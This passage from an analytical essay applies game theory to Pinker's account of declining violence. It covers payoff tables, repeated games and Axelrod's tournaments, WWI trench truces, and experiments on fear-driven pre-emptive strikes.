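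Smaller amounts of concern for the other man can remove greed and leave fear, as they did in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and with Pinker's numbers this happens over a very wide range. Suppose each man values the other's payoff at some fraction of his own. The victim loses twenty-one times what the attacker gains, so a fraction of one twenty-first, or just under 5 percent, removes the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour. To remove the incentive to fight an attacker, the fraction must exceed five sixths. Between those values the men are in an assurance game. If each cares half as much about the other as about himself, peace is the better choice when the other is at least 30 percent likely to be peaceful.

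Pinker uses the same table for reason, the last of the five developments, as for sympathy, but a person comes to give weight to the other's interests in a different way. Sympathy leads him to imagine the other's feelings as if they were his own, while reason leads him to recognize that nothing makes his own interests special and to treat the other's as equivalent. Skill at working out his own advantage would not help, since that calculation leads both men to attack in the original table. If reason makes people more peaceful, it must do so by changing what they value or by helping them design institutions that change the payoffs, and Pinker has both in mind.

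Values also have to change on both sides. If only Adam acquires sympathy or stops enjoying victory, attacking is still Ben's dominant strategy, and it now gets him 10 instead of −50. Pinker makes the same point about societies, arguing that a country that turns pacifist on its own is open to invasion by neighbours that are still warlike.

The table below gives one man's payoffs under each change, assuming the change affects both men. The last column shows how likely the other man must be to keep the peace for peace to be the better choice.

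| | Peace | Victory | Defeat | War | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 | 10 | −100 | −50 | attack always better |
| State, flat penalty of 15 | 5 | −5 | −100 | −65 | 78% |
| State, penalty scaled to each cell | 5 | −5 | −100 | −200 | peace always better |
| Trade, gain of 100 | 105 | 10 | −100 | −50 | 34% |
| Pride reduced by 80 percent | 5 | 2 | −20 | −50 | peace always better |
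| Full sympathy or impartial reason | 10 | −90 | −90 | −100 | peace always better |

Some of these changes remove the dilemma by making peace the dominant strategy. Violence should then fall wherever the new payoffs apply, whatever people there used to expect of one another. Other changes only turn the dilemma into an assurance game, where peace depends on trust. Two districts with the same laws and markets can then end up with different levels of violence, depending on how many of their households are peaceful to begin with.

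### The causal argument

This kind of arithmetic cannot show that any of the five changes took place, or that they made people less violent. To show that, Pinker relies on a causal argument, roughly as follows.

1. People attack more often when attack pays better in comparison with peace.
2. People without effective government faced payoffs in the order of the Pacifist's Dilemma.
3. States, trade, feminization, wider sympathy and the growth of reasoning each moved the payoffs towards peace.
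4. Each of these developments was independent of the decline in violence and came before it.
5. No rival explanation fits the record as well.
6. Therefore these developments caused much of the decline.

The argument is plausible but not proven, since several causes might fit the record about equally well. Pinker considers other causes in the chapter but, according to Knowt, dismisses weapons, competition for resources, wealth and religion because their influence is inconsistent. American homicide, for instance, fell during the Great Depression and rose in the prosperous 1960s.

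The most demanding premise is that each cause was independent of the decline in violence and preceded it. Pinker requires this because a cause that is "part of the very decline we are trying to explain" explains nothing. Saying that killing became rarer because people grew more peaceable, for example, would only restate the decline.

Pinker (2011) applies the test in *A History of Violence*, a lecture he gave shortly before the book appeared. European states abolished judicial torture and many other cruelties mainly in the eighteenth century. Printing passes the test as an explanation, because the efficiency of book production had risen twenty-fivefold by 1700 and most Englishmen could read by the eighteenth century. He therefore suggests that reading taught people to see things from other people's points of view and so made cruelty less appealing. He rejects the explanation that more comfortable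 lives led people to value life more, because English incomes hardly grew before the Industrial Revolution, by which time most of the reforms were in place.

The same test gives a less tidy result for homicide. Eisner's estimates for England had already fallen by more than two thirds by the sixteenth century. Reading spread in the seventeenth century, too late to explain that drop, though it may have come in time for the later, better documented one. Pinker's outside causes for women's growing influence in modern societies include contraception, shop-bought food and labour-saving devices. These arrived after most of the European decline was over, and homicide rose while they spread after 1960. Pinker allows that each of his five forces mattered more in some declines than in others, but women's influence, so far as it depended on modern technology, can have contributed little to the long fall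 in European homicide.

Independence is harder to establish than timing, but the case is fairly good for states. Pinker compares an early ruler to a farmer who stops his cattle from killing one another, because feuds among subjects destroyed wealth that the ruler could have taxed. Such a ruler did not need his subjects to become more peaceful first. The case for trade is more doubtful, since merchants travel more readily where the roads are already safe. Pinker calls trade's profitability "at least partly exogenous", meaning that it has outside causes such as better transport, finance and record-keeping. But he also lists the enforcement of contracts, which is largely the work of states. In a review of the book, Aschwin de Wolf complains that Pinker should have tried harder to separate the pacifying effects of commerce from those of the state. The complaint is fair, because if courts and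 markets grew together, we cannot tell from the timing of the decline in violence which of them was responsible.

Pinker concedes that feminization is not wholly independent either, since a society may be able to adopt gentler values only once it is safe from attack. He traces reason to an additional outside source, the nature of reality, whose logic and facts do not depend on who is thinking about them. But logic was the same in 1300 as in 1800, and a constant cannot explain a change. The explanation must instead lie in schools, books and open debate. It is then an open question whether these grew before violence declined or because it had. Braumoeller adds that the Enlightenment produced a wide range of ideas, many of them far from peaceful. It is circular to credit the Enlightenment with peace on the basis of the ideas now common in peaceful countries.

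### Does the table explain or only redescribe?

A sceptic may say that the payoff table adds nothing to this history, because Pinker's followers can attribute a fall in violence to payoffs that moved towards peace and a rise, such as the one after 1960, to payoffs that moved back. Pinker lists the 1960s among the times when law enforcement retreated and violence returned. Unless somebody has measured that retreat separately from the violence, writing a smaller penalty into the table only records again that violence went up.

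What the payoffs represent is just as adjustable. The kind of fight that declined most in Europe was the tavern quarrel over an insult, which offered little to plunder. For the model to fit such fights, most of the 10 points for victory would have to represent pride. That may well be true, but it needs evidence beyond the fights themselves.

Pinker anticipated part of this. He says that the numbers are arbitrary, that the dilemma is "by no stretch of the imagination a mathematical model", and that he uses it as a second way of conveying what he also explains in words. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses him of passing off invented numbers as evidence, but it also means that the table cannot support the theory and that all the support must come from the historical evidence.

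Later in the chapter, he makes a stronger claim, calling the dilemma "an abstract feature of reality". The two statements are compatible if he means that the order of the payoffs is real and only their sizes are arbitrary. But the order alone does not determine what each remedy achieves. Suppose that war gave each side −95 points instead of −50. The original game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a flat penalty of 15 would now make peace dominant, since a man who fought an attacker would get −110 and one who did not would get −100. With war at −50, the same penalty leaves a problem of trust. Pinker's conclusion that a state "resolves" the dilemma therefore depends on sizes that nobody has measured.

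But the objection is too sweeping, because some results hold for any payoffs ranked in the same order. A bonus for mutual peace can never make peace dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since it does not change the payoffs for someone under attack. This is hard to see in Pinker's claim that commerce takes the worry off the table, but the arithmetic makes it clear. A table of invented numbers can therefore expose a gap in an argument, though it cannot show that the argument is true.

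To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate the payoffs from evidence other than the violence itself, before looking at the homicide rates. Court records might show the chance of conviction and the usual sentence, and tax or customs records the value of goods that could be traded or stolen. Researchers would also need places where one payoff changed for outside reasons while the others stayed the same, such as a district that got royal courts decades before it got a market. Experiments could isolate a single step, such as whether people who have just completed a profitable exchange are less willing to hurt each other, for example by giving electric shocks. Pinker said in 2011 that he knew of no study that had tested this.

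The thresholds imply that a sufficiently heavy penalty on every attack should restrain even people who are certain that their neighbours mean them harm, while trade should restrain only those who already think peace fairly likely. If new markets reduced violence between feuding families as readily as between friendly ones, without changing what the families expected of each other, the one-off Pacifist's Dilemma would be the wrong model of their quarrel, whatever its payoffs.

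## Repeated encounters and retaliation

Adam and Ben are neighbours, so if one attacks today, the other may retaliate at a later meeting. This prospect can deter both from attacking, even if the payoffs of a single meeting stay the same.

Take Pinker's numbers again: 5 for peace, 10 for victory, −100 for defeat and −50 for war. Suppose that after every meeting there is a probability δ (delta) of another one. Both men follow a harsh rule that game theorists call grim trigger: keep the peace until somebody attacks, then attack at every later meeting. A man who always keeps the peace can expect 5 now, 5δ from the next meeting, 5δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). A man who attacks today gets 10 now and war ever after, or 10 − 50δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good if

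5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 − 50δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5 ≥ 10 − 60δ, so δ must be at least 5/60, or 1/12. The threshold is low because an attacker gains 5 points once but loses 55 at each later meeting. With the payoffs of the first Prisoner's Dilemma table (4, 5, 0 and 2), the threshold would be 1/3. Impatience lowers δ just as a smaller chance of meeting does. If Adam is sure to see Ben again but gives that meeting only a tenth of the weight he gives today, his δ is 0.1, which is still just above 1/12.

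The men can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which meeting will be their last. If they knew there would be exactly ten, neither would have anything to lose by attacking at the tenth. Since both would expect that attack whatever they did at the ninth, neither would have a reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod therefore makes an indefinite number of meetings a condition of cooperation. He calls the weight of later meetings the "shadow of the future".

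### Why so low a threshold did not prevent violence

Most of the men who killed each other in European taverns were acquaintances, and many surely had more than a one-in-twelve chance of meeting again. If the condition is that easy to satisfy, some other part of the model must be wrong for these quarrels.

One doubtful assumption is that the victim survives to retaliate. Let *s* be the probability that an attack leads to lasting war, and suppose that otherwise the attacker goes on getting 5 at every meeting, with Ben or with whoever takes over Ben's farm. Peace then requires 5 ≤ *s* × 55δ/(1 − δ). If nine attacks in ten kill the only man who would have retaliated, *s* is 0.1 and δ must be at least 48 percent. If ninety-nine in a hundred do, δ must be at least 90 percent. If every attack kills the victim and nobody avenges him, no value of δ is high enough to keep the peace. This is one reason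 revenge by relatives matters so much in societies without a state.

Maynard Smith and Price, who introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, thought that animals fight with restraint because an opponent would answer dangerous fighting in kind. Leimar and McNamara conclude that later research has shifted the explanation to the loser's remaining chances of reproducing. An animal that could not reproduce after losing has no reason to withdraw, even if its opponent threatens to retaliate. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig.

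The same formula covers attacks that are hard to trace. If Ben can identify who burnt his barn only one time in ten, *s* is again 0.1. Slow detection also makes peace harder to sustain. If Adam can rob Ben at *n* meetings before Ben finds out, peace requires δⁿ to be at least 1/12, so δ must be at least 29 percent for two meetings and 78 percent for ten. Axelrod likewise argues that cooperation is more stable the sooner each side can detect a violation, and he applies this to arms control treaties.

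Men may also disagree about who started a conflict. Adam's cow strays, and Adam, concluding that Ben stole it, takes one of Ben's in return. Ben knows he stole nothing, so he sees the raid as unprovoked and retaliates. Both men are following the rule "never strike first", but each believes the other has broken it. Under grim trigger, this one mistake is enough to cause permanent war.

### Tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments

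Tit for tat is a milder rule than grim trigger. A man who follows it keeps the peace at the first meeting, then does whatever the other man did last time. With Pinker's payoffs, it deters attack under the same condition as grim trigger. A man who attacks at every meeting gets 10 once and −50 thereafter, as he would against grim trigger. A man who attacks once and then returns to peace gets 10, then −100 when the other man retaliates, which leaves him worse off than if he had kept the peace whenever δ exceeds 1/21.

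Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. For the first, he invited fourteen researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs for playing it. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against one that chose at random. The payoffs in each round were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points a match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 points each, and two that always defected would have earned 200. The eight highest-ranked programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect.

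Axelrod published the results of the first tournament before holding the second, which attracted 62 entries. This time he hid the length of the matches. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to avoiding needless conflict, answering provocation, forgiving afterwards and being easy to understand. It never outscored its opponent in a match, but it won on total points because it cooperated successfully with many different programs.

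Later work has shown how much this result depended on the tournament's rules and the programs entered. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to replay it in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won only 11 percent of the time, while two other programs won 30 and 25 percent. Each of those two beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, which is exactly the score a program gets by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Their advantage seems to have come from knowing when the match would end, so it is weak evidence about neighbours who don't know when their dealings will end.

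In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the tournament's surviving code running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the repetitions. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which usually behaves like tit for tat but can escape a cycle of retaliation, won 31 percent. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of moves, an unusually high rate, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Most of the top places went to strategies that computers had developed by training, which exploited weak opponents. In an earlier contest, reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant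 strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 176 strategies played 50,000 tournaments and tit for tat won none of them.

The best strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how the others play. Tit for tat does well among players who are mostly willing to cooperate, but someone surrounded by raiders or easy victims may do better with another strategy.

### Mistakes and how to repair them

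Suppose that Adam and Ben both play tit for tat and that Adam once attacks by mistake. At the next meeting, Ben retaliates, while Adam copies Ben's earlier peacefulness. At the meeting after that, Adam retaliates and Ben is peaceful, and they continue to take turns attacking. Each man therefore alternates between 10 and −100, for an average of −45, which is hardly better than the −50 of permanent war and well below the 5 of lasting peace.

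Only a second mistake can break the cycle. It restores peace if the man whose turn it is to attack does not, but it starts a war if the other man attacks out of turn. In the long run, the pair spend a quarter of their meetings at peace, a quarter at war and half in alternating attacks, which gives each man an average payoff of −33.75 per meeting. Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but do not change these figures, provided that mistakes are independent and equally likely for every move.

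Axelrod's payoffs understate the damage from a cycle of revenge. In his tournaments, alternating defection earned each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so the cycle eliminated only a quarter of the gain from cooperating. With Pinker's payoffs, it eliminates about nine tenths. Even with Axelrod's payoffs, mistakes changed the tournament rankings. When Knight and colleagues reversed one move in a hundred at random, cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, still ahead of tit for tat.

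One remedy is generosity, which means leaving some attacks unanswered. If two neighbours each forgive a third of attacks at random, a mistake leads on average to only two acts of revenge before peace returns. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, but the limit is surprisingly high here. A man still gains nothing by attacking as long as his neighbour answers at least 1/(12δ) of attacks. If another meeting is 90 percent likely (δ = 0.9), the neighbour can forgive nine attacks in ten. Generous versions of tit for tat also finished first and third in a larger tournament that Knight and colleagues ran with both 1980s entries and newer ones, while the original finished fourth.

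The other remedy is contrition, in which a man who has attacked by mistake accepts one act of revenge without answering it, and peace resumes. This is quicker than waiting for chance forgiveness, and it doesn't let deliberate attackers go unpunished. But it works only if the offender knows he was in the wrong. If Adam mistakenly believes that Ben stole his cow, he feels no contrition for taking one of Ben's, and only generosity will end the quarrel.

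Neither repair can undo a killing, and if every reprisal in a feud is fatal, the feud may end or pass to other men before anyone has had the chance to forgive.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and tit for tat are two of countless possible rules. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published a proof, describes the payoffs that such rules can sustain. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than he could guarantee himself whatever the other does. Adam and Ben can each guarantee −50 by always attacking, so if they are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern that gives both an average above −50.

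Permanent peace is one such pattern, and so is extortion. Suppose Adam beats and robs Ben at every second meeting, Ben never resists, and both know that any resistance would bring permanent war. Adam's average payoff is 7.5 and Ben's is −47.5. Since war would give Ben −50, he submits if he cares enough about the future. Permanent war is also an equilibrium, however little either man cares about the future.

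The usual objection is that the theory permits almost any outcome and so explains very little. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, economists who contributed to the theorem, as conceding that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". The objection is right that the theorem does not predict what will happen. The theorem shows that peace without a ruler is possible, which refutes anyone who infers constant war simply from selfishness and the lack of a state, but it gives no reason to expect peace in a particular valley. It does rule out some outcomes. If δ is below 1/12, for example, peace between Adam and Ben cannot last, and predictions of that kind can be tested.

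A further problem is how peace could start among people used to war. A single peaceful newcomer would gain nothing, because everyone he met would beat him once before he fought back. Axelrod argues that a small cluster of people who reciprocate can succeed. With Pinker's payoffs and a 90 percent chance of another meeting, a habitual attacker gets a total of −500 from each acquaintance. A tit-for-tat player gets −550 from an attacker but +50 from another tit-for-tat player, so he comes out ahead if more than about 8 percent of his acquaintances reciprocate.

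### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying volunteers to play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decides whether the match continues. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from fifteen papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played several matches, usually with different partners. The table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match.

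| Type of game | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Lasting cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| It is also the better choice at even odds | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The first two rows partly support the theory. Beginners respond only weakly to the chance of another round, but with practice they largely stop cooperating where cooperation cannot last. About half still defect where it can, so people do not simply settle on the best available equilibrium.

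The third row concerns doubt about the other player. The threshold of 1/12 assumes that Adam is certain that Ben will follow grim trigger. Suppose instead that Ben may be a man who always attacks. A peaceful first move against such a man costs Adam 50 points, the difference between defeat and war. Dal Bó and Fréchette give a formula for how likely the other player must be to cooperate before it is worth trying, and with Pinker's payoffs it yields these values:

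| Chance of another meeting | Required probability that the other man reciprocates |
|---|---|
| 1/12 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 79% |
| 1/2 | 50% |
| 3/4 | 24% |
| 9/10 | 9% |

Repetition thus turns the Pacifist's Dilemma into something like an assurance game. If Adam thinks Ben is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a habitual attacker, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is at least one half, six times the original threshold. In the experiments, even this was not always enough, and high rates of cooperation appeared only where cooperating was worthwhile despite considerable doubt about the other player.

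In some of the games, the temptation to defect was about as small as in Pinker's, with a threshold of about 1/12, although subjects lost rather less when betrayed. In one experiment with a continuation probability of one half, a quarter of the strategies subjects submitted were to always defect. In another with the same payoffs and probability, the researchers estimated from the subjects' choices that half of them always defected. When the probability was three quarters, these figures fell to 12 percent and zero. Across the studies, most behaviour fitted constant defection, grim trigger or tit for tat, and unconditional cooperation was rare. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation made a subject 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next match, usually with somebody else. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore end up cooperating at different rates after a few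 good or bad encounters.

This is probably the best explanation of why people who would meet again still fought. The minimum condition for cooperation is easy to satisfy, but it does not allow for distrust. The evidence is limited because the subjects risked only small sums, saw each of their partner's moves correctly, and could not eliminate him from the game by defecting.

### Reputation and indirect reciprocity

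In the cases discussed so far, only the victim retaliates. In indirect reciprocity, third parties reward or shun someone according to how he has treated others, so peace can last even if the same two people never meet twice.

Suppose that Adam faces a new man each time, and that each man has a probability *i* of knowing his record. Men who know that Adam has attacked a peaceful man attack him on sight, and the rest are peaceful. Once Adam has made such an attack, he does best to attack everyone, which earns him −50 against men who know his record and 10 against men who don't. He does better never to attack first if *i* × δ is at least 1/12, where δ is now the chance that he will have another encounter with anyone. If δ is 90 percent, this condition is met when one stranger in ten knows his record.

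Shunning is a weaker sanction. If people who know Adam's record refuse to deal with him, which gives him a payoff of 0, *i* × δ must be at least 1/2. At the same chance of meeting, 56 percent of strangers would have to know his record. But shunning is safe for those who do it, because they avoid a man who would probably attack them.

For reputation to discourage violence, people must recognise Adam when they meet him, hear true reports of what he did, and know why he did it. If Adam beats a notorious thief and the neighbours hear only that he beat a man, they will shun him, and the next thief will go unpunished because nobody wants to lose his good name. To judge an attack, they need to know the victim's record as well as the attacker's. Gossip may spread this information in a village, at some risk of slander, but it can hardly do so in a large town. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky,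 2022), a survey of the mathematical models, likewise stresses that the scope of cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A well-known record does not always favour peace, however, because a man may want people to know that he hits back.

### Truces in the trenches

The best-known historical case is from the Western Front in the First World War. On quiet stretches, soldiers on both sides often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same, although their commanders forbade this restraint. In some places, snipers left certain marked spots alone or held their fire for an hour each morning. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system from letters, archives and interviews with veterans.

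Axelrod interpreted the informal truces between opposing trenches in the First World War as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the short run, each unit gained by weakening the enemy opposite, whatever that enemy did, because it might have to fight them in a major battle later. But the same small units faced each other for long periods, so either could retaliate if the other broke the truce. Killing a soldier did not prevent retaliation, because his comrades could still respond.

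Several details fit this account. Soldiers shot accurately at harmless targets to show that they could hurt the enemy, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. The truces collapsed when headquarters began to order frequent raids, each of which provoked another. Soldiers could pretend to shoot at the enemy, but they could not fake a raid, because it had to produce prisoners or casualties.

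In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman disputes the payoffs. He argues that holding fire reduced the soldiers' own immediate risk, so they were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shooting from a trench may draw enemy fire. If a soldier is safer keeping his head down whatever the enemy does, he has reason to hold fire even without a threat of retaliation or a repeated game.

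This is convincing for a lone rifleman but less so for artillery, whose crews sat well behind the line. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, recount from Ashworth's book how infantrymen under shellfire persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the enemy gunners to stop. This would have been pointless if restraint had been everyone's best choice anyway. Retaliation evidently helped sustain the restraint, even if the payoffs differed between riflemen and gunners.

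The truces may have been an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma sustained by retaliation. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, 2026) models them this way, with soldiers who prefer mutual restraint even to attacking a passive enemy, and commanders who penalise anyone who keeps a truce. With the assurance payoffs used earlier for Adam and Ben (4 for peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful man, 2 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked), truces spread if more than two thirds of the soldiers observe them. A penalty of 0.5 raises the required share to five sixths, and a penalty above 1 makes truces impossible. A small increase in the penalty can therefore end a seemingly stable truce. But Becchetti and colleagues assumed the assurance payoffs rather than estimating them from evidence, because a one-off Prisoner's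 Dilemma would leave little room for truces. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also allows truces, so their model shows only that an assurance game is a coherent alternative explanation.

Northcott and Alexandrova argue more broadly that the Prisoner's Dilemma explains very little about the trenches under any payoffs. Reprisals were typically three times as heavy as the offence, whereas under tit for tat they would be equal. Breaches were common, and the soldiers needed ways to stop reprisals from multiplying. They also came to see the local rules as moral, which strengthened the truces for reasons outside the game. Most importantly, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and Axelrod's analysis does not account for the other three quarters.

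Most of this is fair, and the last point is to be expected from the folk theorem, because a repeated game has warlike equilibria as well as peaceful ones. Northcott and Alexandrova add that the soldiers understood the logic of reciprocity well without any theory. This reduces the credit due to game theorists, but it strengthens the case that reciprocity helped cause the truces. Explaining where the truces arose requires knowing more about the men involved. Ashworth found them overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives, mostly kept fighting.

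## Attack from fear

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can still hit back. If the first blow may kill or disable the victim, each man has a reason to strike first. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) retell the classic example, which the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960. An armed householder comes face to face with an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other will.

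Suppose the householder counts dying as a loss of 20 and killing the burglar as a loss of 2, for the remorse and legal trouble, and that shooting first would certainly save him. He does better to shoot if he thinks the burglar is more than 10 percent likely to shoot him. He may put the chance above 10 percent even if he is sure the burglar is no murderer, because the burglar might shoot out of fear. The burglar can reason the same way about him. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, or Schelling's dilemma.

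*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates mistrust in the ordinary sense from two other kinds of uncertainty, and the burglary can illustrate all three. The householder may not know what sort of man he is facing, which is mistrust. He may take a hand moving towards the door for a hand moving towards a gun, which is misperception. Or he may lower his own gun without knowing whether the burglar saw him do it, which is misunderstanding. Switching on the light would help with misperception and misunderstanding, but not much with mistrust.

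### How a few aggressors can make everyone attack

In the assurance game at the start of this account, a peaceable man attacked once more than a third of his neighbours were "dominators". In Baliga and Sjöström's model, far fewer dominators are enough to make peaceable people attack, because these people differ by degrees in how reluctant they are to do so.

Adam and Ben choose at the same moment between peace and attack. An attacker loses *c*, an amount that varies from man to man and that only he knows. If the other man is peaceful, the attacker also gains μ (mu) and the victim loses *d*. Adam's payoffs are as follows.

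| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam keeps the peace** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Adam attacks** | μ − *c* | −*c* |

The gain μ measures greed, and the loss *d*, which is larger, measures fear. A man whose cost is below μ attacks regardless of what he expects the other man to do, and one whose cost is above *d* never attacks. A man whose cost is between the two wants to do whatever the other man does.

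Let μ be 1 and *d* be 12, and let costs range evenly from 0 to 10. One man in ten has a cost below 1 and attacks in any case. Now take a man with a cost of 2, who would keep the peace with someone he trusted. Since a tenth of men attack, peace gives him an expected −1.2. Attacking gives him 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so he attacks, and so does everyone else with a cost below 2.1. Now that 21 percent of men attack, fear leads those with costs up to 3.31 to attack too. The share of attackers rises from 10 percent to 21, 33, 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100.

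In general, if everyone with a cost below *x* attacks, the best reply is to attack if one's own cost is below 1 + 1.1*x*. This threshold is always higher than *x*, so the spiral continues until everyone attacks. That is the only equilibrium, even though nine men in ten would not attack if they were sure the other man wouldn't. If μ is cut to 0.1, only one man in a hundred would attack in any case, but the spiral still ends with everyone attacking, after seventeen steps instead of seven.

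Few people can follow a chain of seventeen inferences about other people's fears. But the steps can also happen in real time, if each wave of attacks frightens the next most cautious group into attacking.

The result also depends on who is in the population. If nobody had a cost between 1 and 2.1, the first tenth would frighten no one into joining them. Men who would never attack also stop the spiral. If the loss from being caught unprepared drops from 12 to 6, four men in ten have costs above it and will never attack. The best reply becomes 1 + 0.5*x*, and the process stops at *x* = 2. A fifth of men attack, half of them out of fear. Strong doors or a surgeon nearby could therefore reduce violence by making an attack less harmful to its victim, even if no one became kinder.

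### When talk can stop the spiral

It seems that Adam and Ben need only tell each other that they prefer peace. The difficulty is that a man who means to attack also wants his victim to be peaceful, so he will make the same promise. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which costless messages carry information. Before choosing, each man says either "hawk" or "dove", and the population divides into three groups. With μ at 0.1, *d* at 12 and costs from 0 to 10 as before, their equations give roughly these shares:

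| Group | Share | Message | Action if both say "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 15% | dove | attack |
| Fairly tough | 5% | hawk | – |
| Peaceable | 80% | dove | peace |

Both men keep the peace if both say "hawk", and both attack if their messages differ. A fairly tough man says "hawk" because he most wants to avoid a surprise, and after saying it he always knows what the other will do. This also helps peaceable men, because two men who have both said "dove" know that neither is fairly tough. Otherwise, fear would have spread from the very tough through the fairly tough to everyone else. The chance that both keep the peace rises from zero to about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as μ approaches zero.

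It is hard to imagine real neighbours using a code in which two threats bring peace, while a threat and a promise bring war. It is easier to believe that when outright aggressors are common, nothing a stranger says can make it safe to trust him. With μ at 1, so that a tenth of men would attack in any case, the equations have no solution and this kind of talk fails.

Talk by a third person can make matters worse. Suppose that Adam has a cousin who wants a fight, knows Adam's temper and can insult Ben in public. The cousin insults Ben only when Adam is wavering and the insult will tip him into attacking. Ben understands this and prepares to attack, which gives Adam a reason to attack as well. Both would be better off if they ignored the cousin, but neither can safely do so alone. The cousin's silence also does harm, because it could mean that Adam is going to attack without encouragement, and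 this makes Ben warier.

### Fear in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, used a game to test whether people will hurt a stranger merely because he could hurt them. Two participants each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, while the other lost 1,000 yen and the ability to strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money, so nobody could profit from attacking a peaceful partner. Almost half pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two could press it and so had nothing to fear, and just 1 participant in 26 pressed it.

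Fear was thus the main motive, and it was justified. If two people who both press are equally likely to be first, a person can expect to earn more by pressing than by waiting once the other is more than 18 percent likely to press. Nearly half pressed, so those who attacked could expect to earn more than those who waited.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student had 1,000 yen, and a victim lost 500. Attacking now paid only if the other student was more than one third likely to attack. Overall, 19 percent of the students attacked (30 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women). At that rate attackers lost money on average, so they had overestimated the danger. The experimenters had also divided the students into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group, based on their taste in paintings.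 Students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group.

The attack rate does not follow the monetary risk closely. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues gave each person 500 yen and set the loss from being attacked at 400. Pressing the button to attack therefore made financial sense only if the opponent was more than 40 percent likely to press. About 40 percent of individuals facing another individual still attacked. Groups of three facing a single person attacked about twice as often, which the researchers had not expected. One explanation they offer is that the groups thought a lone opponent would be frightened of them and therefore likely to strike.

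In experiments reported in *Preemptive Strikes*, raising the risk of attack in the same game led participants to strike first more often. In one study, this was partly because they felt less hope.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. At any time, either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost his earnings, had much worse prospects and could no longer strike. They compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. They also found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility. According to Abbink and colleagues, fear led up to 80 percent of the players to strike.

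In their own version, Abbink and colleagues let players buy "rockets". A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets than his opponent. If they had equal numbers, a strike ruined both players. Striking cost money and brought no prize.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and see each other's stock | 45% |
| The same, but stocks are hidden | 10% |
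| One player starts half a rocket ahead, stocks visible | 70% |
| The same head start, with a chance to trade each round | 27% |

Players struck most often when they could see they were stronger, and seldom when they were unsure. They may have acted from fear, but destroying a rival also saved the expense of keeping up with him. The finding on trade comes close to the test that Pinker lacked in 2011. However, attacking a partner also meant giving up all later deals, so trade may have restrained players without making them like their partners better.

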